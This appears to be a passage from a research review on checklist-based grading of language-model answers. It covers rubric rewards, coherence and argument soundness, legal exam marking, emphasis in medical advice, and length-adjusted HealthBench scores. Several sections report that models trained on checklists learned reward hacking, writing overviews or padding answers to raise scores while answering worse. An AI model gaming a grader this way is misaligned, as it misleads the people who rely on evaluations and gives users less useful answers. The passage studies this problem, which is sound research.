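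The comparison with Skywork, a reward model, is less favourable. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is what a checklist trains a model to do. Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, and it still led on AlpacaEval by 41.5 to 37.1 after a correction for length. In early runs, the checklist model also learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a broad item to every list asking whether the answer addressed the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

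Goel, Hazra and colleagues had people make the overall judgements in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten checklist items for each goal, and trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes for each judgement. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the model's average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 after training. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice.

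The experts preferred the trained model's plans for meeting the requirements (77%) and for soundness (73%), but less often for clarity (44%) and feasibility (36%). The plans had become more thorough and more complicated. The study shows that checklist training can produce plans that experts judge to be better overall, but not that it works better than training on overall judgements, because the study had no model trained that way.

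In the medical reward-hacking experiment, by contrast, judges without the checklist mostly preferred the original model. Three precautions that Goel and colleagues took might explain the difference. They penalised plans over 750 words, because they expected checklist rewards to favour longer plans, which are likely to address more items. They gave credit for an item only if that part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, including consistency with the rest of the plan. These guidelines make their method less like a list of independent items. They also chose a version of the model from fairly early in training, before a stronger judge's scores stopped keeping up with the training scores. Nobody has tested which of these precautions mattered most.

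Later results suggest that scoring by parts helps weaker judges most. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 620 pairs of answers, mostly to questions in mathematics, coding and other academic subjects, where the better answer was known. The weakest judge improved from 69.8% accuracy with direct overall scores to 75.4% with weighted criteria. The strongest was slightly less accurate with the structured methods (85.5% to 87.2%) than with direct scores (87.4%). In JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark in Nagl's survey, attorneys' overall comparisons recovered a known order of quality much better than their checklist scores did, which is stronger evidence against the view that judging by parts is more reliable.

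A checklist may also help by telling the judge what to look for, even if the judge doesn't score each item separately. This seems to explain the benefit in two studies. Nagl describes one in which GPT-5 graded 205 student answers from four American law exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 without a marking scheme, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's scheme. Asking it for a separate score on each element brought no further improvement. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, the best version likewise read the whole checklist and gave a single rating.

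### Reasons that can be contested

Nagl also gives a legal argument for checklists that doesn't depend on their accuracy. A grade can decide whether someone may enter a profession, so a candidate who fails needs to know why and be able to challenge the grade. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for a grade. If a candidate raises a substantial objection, the examiners themselves must reconsider the grade, and a court can check whether they marked a defensible answer as wrong.

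Item verdicts suit this process well because a candidate can dispute each one, while a bare preference for one script over another comes with no reasons. Such a preference also ranks the script only against others, so the same script could do better or worse in a different year. Item scores also help developers by showing what to fix. Rao and Callison-Burch used pass rates on separate criteria to improve an agent that reviews academic papers, and its checklist score rose from 0.47 to 0.85.

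The duty to give reasons does not require examiners to use a checklist. German candidates have no right to an explanation of every point, and examiners may depart from their own marking scheme. An examiner can therefore satisfy the law by giving an overall grade and explaining it properly. Nagl objects to comparisons without reasons, and he notes that nobody has tested a method that compares scripts and gives a reason for each criterion. A model's verdicts on checklist items can also look better supported than they are, because a quotation from the answer proves that the passage exists but not that it meets the item.

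The same law forbids some of what a simple checklist does. Examiners may not mark a defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer, or penalise an error again in the steps that follow from it. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who gives good reasons for answering no has nothing to write about B. Scoring the work out of 10 penalises a legitimate answer, while scoring it out of 4 can give full marks for much less work, so the examiner has to decide how much the shorter answer is worth. Nagl suggests reserving a small part of the grade, perhaps a tenth, for an unforeseen but sound solution or for how well the candidate weighted the issues, and awarding it only with a written reason.

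## Coherence and sound argument

A checklist can measure coherence or sound argument only if some of its items cover how parts of an answer fit together. If a travel plan includes a night at a hotel in Lyon and a tour in Lisbon the next morning, an item on whether the plan names a hotel in Lyon won't reveal the conflict. An item on whether the traveller can get from each night's hotel to the next day's first activity would reveal it, but the grader has to read the whole plan to answer that item.

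### Shuffling the sentences

Suppose an answer has $m$ sentences, $u_1$ to $u_m$, and a judge can decide every item by looking at the sentences one at a time. Let $g_i(u)$ be 1 if sentence $u$ states the fact that item $i$ asks for, and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict on the item is then

$$s_i = \max_{j} \, g_i(u_j)$$

If an item's verdict depends on the maximum score among the sentences, their order doesn't affect it. Order doesn't affect an item that forbids a fault either, since the judge checks that no sentence contains it. Shuffling the sentences therefore changes no verdict, and the score stays the same however the grader combines the verdicts. Ten sentences can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and all would get the same score, although most would be hard to follow. A list made up only of such items therefore can't measure coherence.

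The argument assumes that a sentence means the same thing wherever it appears, but shuffling a text can change who "she" seems to be in "She resigned the next day." Methods that split a text into separate facts often replace such pronouns with names, which removes even this clue that the order has changed.

A checklist could include an item for each pair of neighbouring sentences on whether the second follows naturally from the first. A ten-sentence text would need nine such items, and they would catch most shuffles of its sentences. But every link can be acceptable in a text that has no overall point: "The museum opens at nine. Until 2006, astronomers counted nine planets. In 2006, Italy won the World Cup." *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey, distinguishes local coherence, or how well a response connects with its context, from global coherence,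 or whether all the sentences are logically organised. Items on the order of every pair of sentences would determine the whole sequence, but ten sentences would need 45 items and a hundred would need 4,950.

### True statements in a false story

Fact-checking methods provide a practical test of the shuffling argument. FActScore, a widely used one, splits a text into short factual statements and checks each against a source, so it is in effect a checklist with one item per statement. It reports the percentage of statements that the source supports.

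*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from texts that should defeat this method. The texts are based on 1,303 summaries of television episodes and works of literature. GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version contains only events that happened, but it puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

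Zheng and colleagues made four false versions of each summary and measured the disruption by the share of event pairs whose order had changed. The share was 80% to 90% in the version that was easiest to detect and 5% to 15% in the hardest. For a summary with ten events, the hardest version reverses only 3 to 6 of the 45 pairs.

The table shows how well four methods separated correct summaries from false ones. Guessing would score 50, and a score of 100 would mean that the method rated every correct summary above every false one.

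| Method | What the judge checks | Easiest version | Hardest version | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| One overall rating | The whole summary | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Each fact, and the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

Every method used GPT-4o-mini as the judge except AlignScore, which used a smaller model trained for the purpose. Checking facts one at a time was no better than guessing, as expected from the shuffling argument.

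DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It treats events separately from descriptive facts, such as that an octopus has three hearts, whose order doesn't matter. If $\alpha$ is the proportion of facts that are events, the score is

$$\alpha \, S_E \, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and $S_O$ is the share of event pairs in the right order. Take a summary with eight events and two descriptive facts, all of them true, in which 7 of the 28 event pairs are reversed. FActScore gives it 1.00, while DoveScore gives it $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.80$.

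Adding one check on a relation therefore raised a method based on separate facts from chance to roughly the level of an overall rating. This is some evidence that a better checklist can capture such qualities. But neither approach did well, and the overall rating was slightly ahead on the hardest version. The best judge in the study was a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would detect the same stories.

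Events in the false stories were in a different order than in the source, so a judge needed to compare the two to find the fault. Two annotators checked 200 of the stories and found that 94% to 98% at each level of difficulty read smoothly. A judge asked only whether the text was coherent would have had little reason to object.

Besides order, a list of separate facts can lose track of which facts belong to the same person. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. The biography describes a man who never existed, but it scored 100% because each statement is true of some Dick Hanley.

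The revised measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against a single person's Wikipedia page. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Facts checked separately | Facts checked by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
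| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The change reversed the order of the two weaker models. Llama was good at copying sentences from the pages it retrieved, so its individual facts were usually right, but Tulu was better at distinguishing between different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a distinguishable biography for each person it mentioned. A developer choosing between Llama and Tulu by the first column would have picked the model whose biographies were more misleading.

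D-FActScore still consists of yes-or-no verdicts on small statements, but the judge has to know which other statements a fact belongs with before deciding whether it is true. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that their measure doesn't cover other false relations. For example, a text could say that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and concern the right places, but the second doesn't explain the first.

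Researchers have since tried to preserve more of these relations when they split a text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a yes-or-no annotation question about whether the smaller claims keep any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relationship in the original sentence. *TriQua* (2026) attaches qualifiers to facts, so that "the drug works in patients over 60" need not become "the drug works". Both help with relations that are stated in the text. The false order in MontageLie is harder to handle because readers infer the cause themselves. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies a similar problem in feeds of true posts arranged to suggest a false conclusion. It separates the question of whether each post is true from the question of how well the posts together support the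 conclusion.

### Coherence as a set of yes-or-no questions

The best evidence that a checklist can measure coherence comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which tested checklists on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that people had rated for coherence and three other qualities. The researchers wrote three yes-or-no questions about coherence, and GPT-4o expanded these to 23. A summary's score was the share of questions that a judge model answered "yes". For comparison, the same judge models gave each summary a single coherence rating from 1 to 5 using G-Eval, an established method.

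For all 12 judge models, the checklist scores ranked the summaries more like the human ratings did than the judges' single ratings did. With Mistral-Large, the most accurate judge of coherence, the rank correlation was 0.64 for the checklist and 0.59 for the single rating. With GPT-4o, the difference was much larger (0.56 against 0.19). The judges also agreed with each other more when they used the checklist. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, all 12 together reached 0.42 with the checklist and 0.08 with the rating. Agreement hardly improved when the researchers converted the ratings for all four qualities to yes or no, which suggests that little of the gap arose because yes or no is easier to agree on than a number from 1 to 5.

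The coherence result was weaker on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations where judges score one reply at a time. There the checklist had the higher rank correlation for only six of the 12 models. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists don't always improve a model's evaluations.

None of this contradicts the shuffling argument, because a judge has to read the whole summary to answer any of the researchers' three questions. The questions are whether the summary stays on its central topic, presents information in a logical order, and has a point of view consistent with the source. Shuffling the sentences could easily change the answer about logical order.

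Lee and colleagues gave the judges several questions in each prompt, grouped by topic, along with the full article and summary. In a pilot, asking one question at a time made no noticeable difference.

*CheckEval* therefore splits coherence into narrower ideas, but still judges each one across the whole text. Its items are overall judgements of limited scope, close to what other researchers call analytic grading. The experiment gives good evidence that several narrow questions about a whole text can work better than one broad rating, but no evidence that questions about separate sentences could replace those whole-text questions.

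Yes-or-no questions about coherence may be harder to answer for longer texts. Lee and colleagues point out that the first half of a longer text may be coherent and the second half unclear, so neither yes nor no is a good answer to a question about the whole. A checklist could include separate items for each section, but it would then also need items on how the sections fit together.

### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

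The same difficulty arises with arguments, where philosophers have worked out more exactly which qualities belong to which parts. An argument offers premises in support of a conclusion. Few everyday arguments are sound in the strict sense of formal logic, in which the conclusion must follow from true premises, so theorists often ask instead whether an argument is cogent, meaning that its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, define these terms as follows:

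- A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief.
- A premise is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion.
- The premises are sufficient if, together, they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

A judge can usually decide whether a premise is acceptable by looking at that premise alone. The judge also needs the conclusion to decide whether the premise is relevant, and needs all the premises together to decide whether they are sufficient. In the memo about the price cut, the premise that sales rose afterwards is true and relevant to whether the cut worked, so it would pass a checklist item for each. The argument still fails because the premises are not sufficient to rule out the competitor's closing as the cause.

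Relevance can depend on other premises too. A suspect's fingerprints on a kitchen knife are evidence against him until the reader learns that the knife came from his own kitchen. A checklist item that gives credit for citing the fingerprints as evidence would then reward a bad argument.

Argumentation should also be what Wachsmuth and colleagues call globally sufficient, meaning that it adequately answers the objections its author could have anticipated. This limit is needed because the number of possible objections may be infinite. A checklist author can list the obvious objections to a proposal in advance, but other objections depend on the particular argument the model makes.

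### Statements that conflict only together

Consistency seems at first to be a relation between two statements, so a checklist might have an item for every pair. Pairs aren't always enough. Consider three statements in a travel guide:

1. If the bridge is closed, the number 12 bus takes another route.
2. The bridge is closed.
3. The number 12 bus is taking its usual route.

The table lists every possible situation and shows which statements would be true in it.

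| Bridge closed? | Bus on another route? | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | False |
| No | No | True | False | True |

The statements "if A then B", "A" and "not B" cannot all be true, but any two of them can be true together. A judge who compared them only in pairs would therefore find no contradiction.

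Checking groups of three wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a report says that a city has £100 million to spend and, in ten separate places, that a different one of its ten departments will receive at least £11 million. The eleven statements can't all be true, because the grants come to at least £110 million, but any ten of them can be. Without one of the grants, the other nine could total £99 million, which is within the budget, and without the budget figure, the grants have no limit to exceed. A judge would have to consider all eleven statements together to find the mistake.

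A single yes-or-no item can still express the requirement, for example by asking whether the grants fit within the budget, which a judge could check with simple addition. But that question involves more than one part of the report, and someone writing the checklist in advance may not know that the report will contain a budget. A more general item, "the report doesn't contradict itself", covers every case but leaves the judge to find any contradiction.

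### When every premise is probably true

Even if each premise passes its own item, an argument that needs all of them may be weak. Suppose a forecast depends on ten independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true. A judge who asks of each premise whether it is probably true will answer yes ten times, for a full score. The chance that all ten are true is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Each of the ten premises would need to be about 99% likely for there to be a 90% chance that all of them are true. The forecast might still come true if a premise is false, but the argument for it would have failed.

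The chance that all ten premises hold depends on how they are related. It can be as high as 90% if they tend to be true or false together, and as low as zero if they tend to fail in different circumstances, because ten 10% risks that never overlap add up to 100%.

An argument's strength also depends on how it uses its premises. If any one of the same ten premises would be enough to establish the conclusion, the argument fails only if all ten are false. If the premises are independent, the chance of that is one in ten billion. The item verdicts and their weighted sum are the same in both cases, so a grader has to know the argument's structure to tell the weak argument from the overwhelming one.

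Checklist items can sometimes capture soundness completely, as they do for formal proofs. In a formal proof, each line is either an assumption or follows by a stated rule from earlier lines. A judge or a computer program can check the lines one by one, and if every line passes, the whole proof is valid. The items work because each one tests whether a line follows from the lines it relies on, not whether it is true by itself. The rule for combining the verdicts must also be strict, so that one failed line fails the proof. In an equally weighted sum, a proof with 19 valid steps out of 20 would score 95%, although the invalid step may leave the theorem unproved.

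Checks of this kind are also useful outside mathematics. Chen and colleagues describe process-level rubrics, which assess the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, partly to catch correct answers reached by faulty logic. But in ordinary prose, a step usually makes the next one likely rather than certain, so many individually reasonable steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion. A later fact can also undermine an earlier step, as with the fingerprints.

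### How people rate arguments and their parts

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three annotators rate short texts from online debate sites for overall quality and for 14 narrower qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 3. The table shows how strongly some of the narrower qualities correlated with overall quality in the 304 texts that all three annotators considered arguments.

| Quality | What the annotator judges | Correlation with overall quality |
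|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether the premises are worthy of belief | 0.66 |
| Relevance | Whether the premises bear on the conclusion | 0.61 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the premises together give enough support | 0.74 |
| Arrangement | Whether the issue, arguments and conclusion are in the right order | 0.59 |
| Cogency | The logic of the argument as a whole | 0.84 |
| Effectiveness | Whether it persuades its audience | 0.81 |
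| Reasonableness | Whether it helps to resolve the issue | 0.86 |

Sufficiency was more closely related to overall quality than acceptability or relevance was, and much more closely related to cogency (0.84, compared with 0.64 for acceptability and 0.61 for relevance). The annotators' majority gave 124 texts the top score for relevance and 25 the lowest, but gave only 13 the top score for sufficiency and 172 the lowest. A checklist that mainly rewards relevant points would therefore miss much of the difference between weak and strong arguments on these sites. Only one text got the top majority score for answering objections.

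These correlations don't show that annotators built their overall verdicts from the narrower ones. The same person gave all the ratings for a text, so there may have been a halo effect. The study also reports only correlations between pairs of ratings, so it's unclear whether a weighted sum of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency could have reproduced the overall rating.

The study provides some evidence against the view that judging by parts is more reliable. The highest agreement between two annotators on overall quality was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.26 to 0.50 for the narrower qualities. However, the annotators rated broad qualities on a scale rather than giving verdicts on specific items, and thinking about the narrower qualities may have helped them agree on the overall one.

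On JudgmentBench, the legal benchmark in Nagl's survey, attorneys' overall comparisons beat their checklist scores. This result is weaker evidence about arguments in particular, because the benchmark's answers were written at three levels of quality and may have differed in completeness and style as well as in reasoning.

### Errors that follow from earlier ones

Legal grading also shows that the right verdict on one item can depend on what the candidate wrote about another. Suppose an exam asks whether a buyer can cancel a contract and get a refund. She had 14 days to cancel and sent notice on 20 March. The correct answer is that the contract began on 10 March, so the deadline was 24 March, her notice was in time and she gets a refund.

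Candidates C and D wrongly date the contract to 1 March and calculate a deadline of 15 March. C concludes that the notice was late and the buyer gets nothing. D says that the notice was in time and the buyer gets a refund, which contradicts D's own deadline. The table gives one point for each step and scores the candidates in two ways.

| Step | C, against the answer key | D, against the answer key | C, given C's earlier steps | D, given D's earlier steps |
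|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the notice was in time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether a refund is due | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |

D scores higher if the judge compares each step with the answer key, because D contradicts itself in a way that happens to lead back to the right result. C scores higher if the judge instead checks whether each later step follows from the candidate's own earlier steps. The items about later steps are still yes-or-no questions, but answering them requires looking at the earlier steps.

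C's last three results are what German lawyers call follow-on errors. Nagl defines these as reasoning that is wrong, or open to criticism, only because of an earlier decision in the solution. The German rule against penalising an error twice applies to them, but the examiner doesn't have to ignore them entirely and can judge how much they should count.

This rule conflicts with a prerequisite rule, which gives credit for a later item only if its prerequisite is met. C would then lose credit for every step after the wrong date. Which rule is better depends on the purpose of the grade. An exam tests whether the candidate can reason about law, and C reasoned correctly after making one mistake. But a buyer who relied on C's answer as advice would lose her refund, however well the later steps followed. A score of 3/4 could therefore be far too generous for an AI system that gives legal advice.

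A related problem arises when a question has more than one defensible answer. Under the German rule on defensible solutions, graders may not mark such a solution wrong if the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The rule does not guarantee full marks, so a defensible solution with weak arguments can still earn less than a stronger one.

Suppose a contract clause has two defensible readings, one narrow and one broad, and each leads to a different remedy. If a checklist has one item for each reading and one for each remedy, a consistent answer can meet only two of the four. An answer that adopts the narrow reading but awards the remedy for the broad one also meets two. A grader can distinguish these answers by scoring each reading together with its remedy and counting only the higher score, which gives the consistent answer 2/2 and the inconsistent one 1/2. This works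 only for readings and remedies that the checklist's author has foreseen.

Nagl proposes several safeguards for a model that grades law exams. The checklist would give credit for arguments as well as results and include a separate path for each known solution. The model would judge later steps against the candidate's own earlier decisions and refer unforeseen solutions to the examiner. Nobody has tested an automatic grader on scripts with follow-on errors or defensible alternatives. Nagl's survey also found no test of how pairwise comparison handles defensible alternatives, so it is unknown whether judges who compare whole answers are fairer to unusual but sound solutions.

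## Appropriate emphasis

An answer can be coherent and well argued and still mislead a reader by stressing the wrong points. Which point should come first, get the most space or be stated most forcefully depends on the reader. A cardiologist reading about chest pain may want a page on electrocardiograms, while someone having chest pain needs to read "call an ambulance" first.

### Why thirty points can't all stand out

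A long enough answer can mention any number of points, but it can't make all of them prominent. If the text on point $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and the whole answer has length $L$, the point's share of the space is $p_i = \ell_i / L$, and

$$\sum_i p_i = 1$$

If a checklist counts a point as emphasized when it gets at least a fifth of the text, no more than five points can pass. Similarly, only one point can come first. Emphasis also depends on contrast, so a warning in bold stands out less if every other sentence is also in bold.

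Checking whether an answer stresses a point differs from checking whether it mentions the point. An answer could stress any one of thirty points, but not all thirty at once, so the checklist's author has to compare the points and choose a few before writing the items.

Every addition also makes the existing points less prominent. Adding $d$ characters to an answer of $L$ characters multiplies each existing point's share of the text by $L/(L+d)$. The checklist for the man with pressure in his chest has one critical item with weight 5 and ten minor items with weight 1 each. Three answers contain the same 100-character sentence telling him to call an ambulance. One is short and also covers two minor items, while the other two are long and cover all ten.

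| Answer | Length in characters | Share of the critical sentence | Characters before it | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, advice first | 500 | 20% | 0 | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| Long, advice first | 5,000 | 2% | 0 | 15/15 = 1.00 |
| Long, advice in the middle | 5,000 | 2% | 2,500 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

At 1,500 characters a minute, the man would take 1 minute and 40 seconds to reach the advice in the last answer. The other long answer is much safer, but it has the same checklist score, and its critical sentence takes up the same share of the text. An item on emphasis would have to cover the critical sentence's position as well as its share of the text.

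*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that checklists can reward additions that make an answer less focused. When the researchers added relevant but unrequested material to a small model's answers to 300 medical prompts, the checklist score rose by 22.7 points out of 100. But the share of answers that passed a separate item, on including only helpful material and avoiding repetition, fell by 25 percentage points. In a related test on 35 prompts, added material raised the score by 41.4 points when it came at the end and by 40.3 when the researchers worked it into the answer, so its position hardly affected the score. They didn't test moving the key advice itself.

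### Spin in reports of medical trials

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects expert readers. They chose abstracts of cancer trials in which the new treatment had not done significantly better on the main outcome, but the conclusion made it sound successful. They then rewrote each abstract without spin, at nearly the same length. They randomly assigned half of 300 clinicians to assess an abstract with spin and the other half to assess one without it. None knew what the study was testing.

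With spin, the clinicians rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale of 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Their interest in reading the full article was also 0.77 points higher, but they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. The effect on perceived benefit is small, and the interval nearly reaches zero. But the clinicians were unusually experienced, since they had published or run trials or reviewed grant applications.

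One of the abstracts described a breast cancer trial with 400 patients. The disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress on the new treatment and 3.4 months on the older one, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.43). The original abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective", with results slightly in its favour. The rewritten abstract concluded that it was not more effective, added the similar death rates for the two treatments, and removed some flattering figures on how long responses lasted. Spin is therefore a mixture of emphasis, wording and selection, and comparing the original and rewritten abstracts can't show how much of the effect came from emphasis alone.

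In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment by more than it had raised the clinicians' ratings. Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries the models wrote. Three models that judged these summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the summary came from an abstract with spin.

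Yet when Yun and colleagues asked models whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. A judge can therefore recognise spin when a checklist item covers it, even if spin would distort its overall rating. This supports using checklists, though the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### How models shift emphasis

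News articles allow a cleaner test because an editor can reorder the facts without changing anything else. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, had a model rewrite 60 short articles to favour or disfavour someone in the story without changing the facts. Some versions changed only the order and prominence of the facts, while others used loaded words. Three other models then looked for the slant. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.19 to 0.31 at detecting changes of order and 0.39 to 0.60 at detecting loaded words. The model that did best on both also reported a slant in 75% of the unaltered articles.

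When the models tried to rewrite the articles neutrally, they reversed only 1% to 4% of the changes in order. This low rate may overstate their failure, because they never saw the originals and another order might have been equally fair. Liu also didn't test whether the slanted versions misled readers.

A summary has to change the emphasis, since it leaves most of the source out. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had GPT-5.4-mini cut 300 company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then decided whether each full filing and each summary supported a negative, neutral or positive view of the company as an investment. Their decisions differed between the summary and the full filing in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they reread the full filing.

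Context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. Restoring the missing context brought back the original decision in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of random or routine facts. Telling the summariser to preserve context lowered the rate of changed decisions from 31.5% to 21.2%, with summaries of about the same length, so lack of space was only part of the problem. But the readers were all models, and a changed decision isn't necessarily a worse one.

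Other studies found similar shifts:

- Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested small or older models on news interviews and product reviews. The summaries changed the overall sentiment in 21.86% of cases and gave too much weight to the opening in 5.94%.
- Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission.
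- Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined excessive force in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Three of the models stated conclusions more broadly than the original research in 26% to 73% of cases, for example by dropping details that limited a finding's scope.

### Asking whether the advice is clear

Some checklists include items on emphasis. One of HealthBench's "consensus" items, which physicians wrote for situations that recur across many conversations, says that an emergency referral "should not be overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". A judge can use it to fail an answer that buries the referral, such as a reply of more than 10,000 characters to a parent whose baby had a fever.

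The item can also fail good answers. It requires enough urgency without too much alarm, so an answer with a clear, prominent referral and one alarming phrase could get the same verdict as one that hides the referral. A judge might also apply "verbose" to the whole reply and fail a long answer that opens with the right advice.

Physicians often disagree about these items. On the items about emergency referrals, they agreed with each other at 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with them equally well. Verdicts may be less certain when answers are long. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for a model's answers before checklist training, another judge passed 27.5% of the consensus items that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training had made the answers about four times as long, it passed 44% to 46% of them.

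The consensus items also no longer distinguish much between the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a score of about 95% for each of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### Adjusting the score for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet checklist items, and OpenAI now corrects its health scores for this. It ran several models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rose with length, and subtracted that amount:

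$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - k \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length in characters, and $k$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, which covers tasks for clinicians. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points. The table shows the effect on HealthBench scores.

| Model | Mean length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
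| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score but the lowest adjusted one. On HealthBench Professional, the length correction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. For the consensus items, $k$ is only 0.20, which suggests that extra length barely helps answers meet them, though scores near 95% also leave little room to improve.

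The correction removes much of the reward for padding, but it also penalises length that a reader needs, such as a full treatment plan that a clinician has requested. It also doesn't account for where information appears in an answer. Among the three answers about chest pain, the HealthBench correction would lower both long ones from 100 to 82.1 and raise the short one from 46.7 to 55.6. The answer with the advice in the middle would still score over 26 points more than the short one.

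Making answers shorter does not necessarily improve their emphasis either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length during checklist training, and the answers became 42% shorter. Their score on the consensus items rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, while the untrained model scored 54.1.

### Reserving marks for the weighting of issues

Law examiners face a similar problem when a candidate spends three pages on a side issue and one paragraph on the central question. They tend to give more credit for discussing major issues than minor ones, and a checklist can reflect this by weighting the major items more heavily. But a candidate who covers every item will still get full marks, even if the essay's proportions are strange.

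Nagl proposes reserving up to a tenth of the grade for such matters. An examiner who gave a written reason could then deduct marks when a side issue takes over, even if nobody had foreseen which one would. Some German marking schemes instead let the grader distribute a pool of points by overall impression. Nagl rejects this because a second grader would have nothing to check.

An examiner could still penalise a candidate whose priorities were unusual but defensible, although the candidate could challenge the written reason. Limiting the deduction to a tenth of the marks reduces the harm from such mistakes, but it also makes the remedy weak. An otherwise perfect medical answer that buried the emergency advice could still score 90 out of 100. Nagl says that grading schemes of this kind still need testing.

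### One item for the most important point

A simpler solution may be enough when one point matters far more than the rest. The checklist's author could include an item on whether the first sentence tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance. Almost any judge could answer it, and it would distinguish the two long answers in the example. Only a few points in an answer can stand out, but this item would require just one.

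The closest experiment, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, gives this idea some support. The researchers added one item to every training checklist, on whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. The trained model's score on the consensus items rose from 26.0 to 34.2, recovering about 29% of the drop caused by training, and its score on the ordinary checklist didn't fall. The new item carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, far more than a typical item. But heavier weights alone didn't help. When the researchers instead tripled the weights of critical items and gave no weight to formatting and duplicate items, the consensus score was 25.3.

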